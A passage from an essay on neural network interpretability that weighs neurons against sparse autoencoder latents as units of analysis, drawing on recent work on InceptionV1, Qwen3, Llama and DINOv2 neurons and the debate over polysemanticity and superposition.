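The alternative is to change one unit and measure the effect on the output. Suppose that suppressing a "robin" latent lowers a classifier's score for robins. The classifier evidently depends on that latent's direction, but suppressing a "bird" latent might lower the score too. The two directions probably also overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, subtracting a vector of length 1 along "robin" also reduces the component along "bird" by 0.6. A successful intervention at one level therefore doesn't rule out the others.

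In a better comparison, the researcher fixes how much the output may change, counts how many units of each kind the network needs to stay within that limit, and prefers the kind with the lowest count. But a single unit consisting of the whole layer would always give the lowest count. The count is therefore informative only alongside a limit on how complicated each unit can be, which the researcher has to choose.

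Neurons have a claim that other units lack. A neuron in a simple network computes one number,

h = σ(w · x)

where x is the incoming activation, w is a list of learned weights and σ is a fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Later layers receive h multiplied by further learned weights. The network applies σ to each neuron separately. If the weighted sums for two neurons are 1 and −1, the rule gives 1 and 0. Someone might prefer to describe the pair by their sum, 0, and their difference, 2. Applying the rule to those numbers changes neither, and converting back gives 1 and −1 again, which is the wrong answer. The network's own arithmetic therefore singles out the neurons, whatever dictionary an analyst would like to use. The network's designer still decides how many neurons there are.

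### The cat-and-car neuron

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that unrelated concepts share neurons. If that is right, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are better units to study than neurons.

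Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that view in 2020 but has since abandoned it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard examples. After looking again at the familiar grid of images, Cammarata concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. Pointed cat faces and car fronts seen at an angle both contain this contour. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

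HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that round shapes inhibit the neuron, and that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The revised essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Both descriptions can therefore be correct. The neuron detects at least two concepts at the level of objects and one at the level of contours.

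A single phrase that covers both kinds of image proves little, since Watanabe's theorem guarantees that some predicate covers any pair of things. "V shape" is better than an arbitrary predicate because it predicts new cases. Someone who knew only that the neuron responded to cats and cars would have no reason to expect a response to the corner of a pool table. A decisive test would use pictures that fit only one of the two descriptions, for example cats at angles that hide the V and many other kinds of pointed objects. If the cats with hidden Vs still produced a strong response, the description would have to include "cat" again.

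An observer may also lack the concept that unifies a unit's responses. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The examples that activate it might look like a mixture to that person, although the model is tracking a single quantity.

The next layer's use of the neuron also matters. If the neuron gives 5 for both a cat and a car, a later neuron that receives only this number can't distinguish them, but one that also receives input from a fur neuron can. Suppose the fur neuron gives 4 for the cat and 0 for the car, and the later neuron adds the two inputs, subtracts 6 and replaces negative results with zero. It then gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the car (the figures are invented). The V-shape neuron supplies one of the inputs used to recognise cats, and could supply the same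 input for recognising cars. "V shape" therefore describes the single neuron better than "cat" does, because "cat" describes what the two neurons do together.

Cammarata makes a similar argument about another well-known example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons should recombine those dog neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that no later neurons do this, and now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition. This finding is stronger evidence than a new name for a neuron, because it concerns how the network uses the information.

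### Wider networks have narrower neurons

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original network to 99–100% in the improved one. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron covering many kinds of car, and large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

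This closely resembles feature splitting, but without an SAE. The neurons in each network may be the units it computes with, but what they represent shifts from "car" towards particular kinds of car as the designer adds neurons. The fourth test could therefore give a definite answer for each network without identifying a privileged level for image recognition in general.

Even a neuron with a clear meaning can represent something narrower than the concept people would name. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article on InceptionV1, reports that the model's curve neurons have no meaningful second function. Each one responds to its own range of orientations, and together they cover every orientation. An analyst could describe this part of the network with one concept, "curve", or with a separate concept for each neuron. The single concept gives a shorter description, but it leaves out the orientations,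 which a later neuron would need to distinguish the top of a circle from the bottom.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and separated some polysemantic neurons into features with more unified meanings. This supports the older view that some neurons should be divided into smaller units. But an SAE can also split a concept that the network uses as a single unit, so finding cleaner features doesn't prove that InceptionV1 computes with them. A more direct test would be to suppress each feature from a split neuron separately and compare how later layers respond.

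### What counts as one job

The figure that attracted most attention to Cammarata's essay comes from a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. The model's neurons can have positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each side, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons is a choice about granularity. If the poles were independent, the 90% of poles with one function would imply that about 81% of neurons had one function on each side, and those two functions could differ. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how weak a response one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, an auditor could count closely related idioms in two languages as one function or two. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project could interpret only about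 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, so the 90% figure does not show how much language models have changed since 2023.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this is one job depends on whether a chain of associations counts as a concept. Another neuron supports Cammarata more clearly. It responded to "pr", to web addresses in base64 and to some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr" in them.

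Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron, which on this view is because the network treats them as similar.

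That answer helps rebut the claim that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but it doesn't help choose a level of description. If sharing a neuron is itself evidence that the network represents two things as similar, no neuron could ever count as mixed. Retraining the same network several times would make it easier to check whether the groupings follow real similarities. If they do, related combinations should recur. If they result from superposition, they should differ from run to run, because superposition allows many almost equally good ways to combine unrelated concepts. Even if related combinations did recur, the 90% figure would be little evidence about grain, because "one job" can be as broad as "things to do with the Titanic" or as narrow as a pair of letters.

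### Switching off neurons in language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, measures what neurons do instead of judging what they mean. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the responses in those blocks raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of the computation therefore passes through a small share of the neurons at any one time.

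Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's responses into "modes", based on which earlier neurons drove them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for "tornado". Defining a mode by its causal role avoids arguments over whether two topics are related. But a program still has to cluster the roles, so choosing the number of clusters is again a problem.

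They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a weak test of level, because a broad description such as "places in the western United States" might also distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and used predictions of its strength on each token to repair the damage. The predictions achieved 73% of the maximum repair possible with this method. Repeating that test with broader and narrower descriptions of the same neuron would show how specific a description needs to be.

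inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how the number of neurons in use changes with size. Across 23 language models, it allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. The larger model must have roughly 35 times as many neurons in total. If neurons become narrower as models grow, as Cammarata found for cars, a full account of one prediction would be expected to involve more of them. Each unit becomes easier to describe while the complete description gets longer.

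A neuron that responds to unrelated topics, such as computer security and the Bible, can still have the same effect on the output in each case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

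A single neuron is still often too small a unit to explain a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons can steer a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. So neurons are useful for intervening on a model, but they don't clearly outperform units that analysts construct.

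*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that the fourth test requires. The researchers traced language models' behaviour through neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE latents did. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons carried out intermediate steps that the researchers could steer.

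The tie between neurons and latents removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but it doesn't show that the neuron is the right level. A linguist treats "the subject is plural" as one concept, while about 100 neurons control the agreement. That larger unit might be enough to explain why the verb is "are", but correcting a rare error might require knowing which of the neurons caused it. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries about the related problem of completeness, since understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee that it plays no other role in combination with other neurons.

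The best level may also differ between parts of the same network. In a transformer, the design behind these language models and many vision encoders, neurons add their results to a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this list but not in the neurons, because using superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and the list needs compression more. If that is right, neurons could be good units for describing how the network computes, while SAEs would still be useful for describing what it passes on. Many SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 work on the passed-on activations, so we can't apply evidence about neurons in language models directly to those SAEs.

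### Different tasks use different concepts

An image encoder such as DINOv2 also has no single output to measure its units against. Other programs use its activations to name objects, outline them or estimate how far away they are. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2's activations and examined which latents these tasks relied on.

Classification drew on latents called "Elsewhere" concepts, which respond everywhere in an image except on the object being classified. In a photograph of a robin, such a latent for robins would be active on the branch and the sky but inactive on the bird. Segmentation relied on latents for boundaries, while depth estimation used three kinds of cue available to a single eye.

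These differences don't match the steps from "animal" to "bird" to "robin". An "Elsewhere" latent can indicate something as specific as a robin, but it covers most of the picture instead of the bird or one of its parts. A boundary latent covers a thin strip and may apply to both birds and chairs. The results suggest that the level in use depends on the task. For example, suppressing a boundary latent might not change the species name the network gives, but it might make a program that outlines the robin miss its wing. An experimenter who checked only the species name might wrongly conclude that the concept was unused. However, a single dictionary of 32,000 latents can't show whether coarser or finer concepts would explain each task better.
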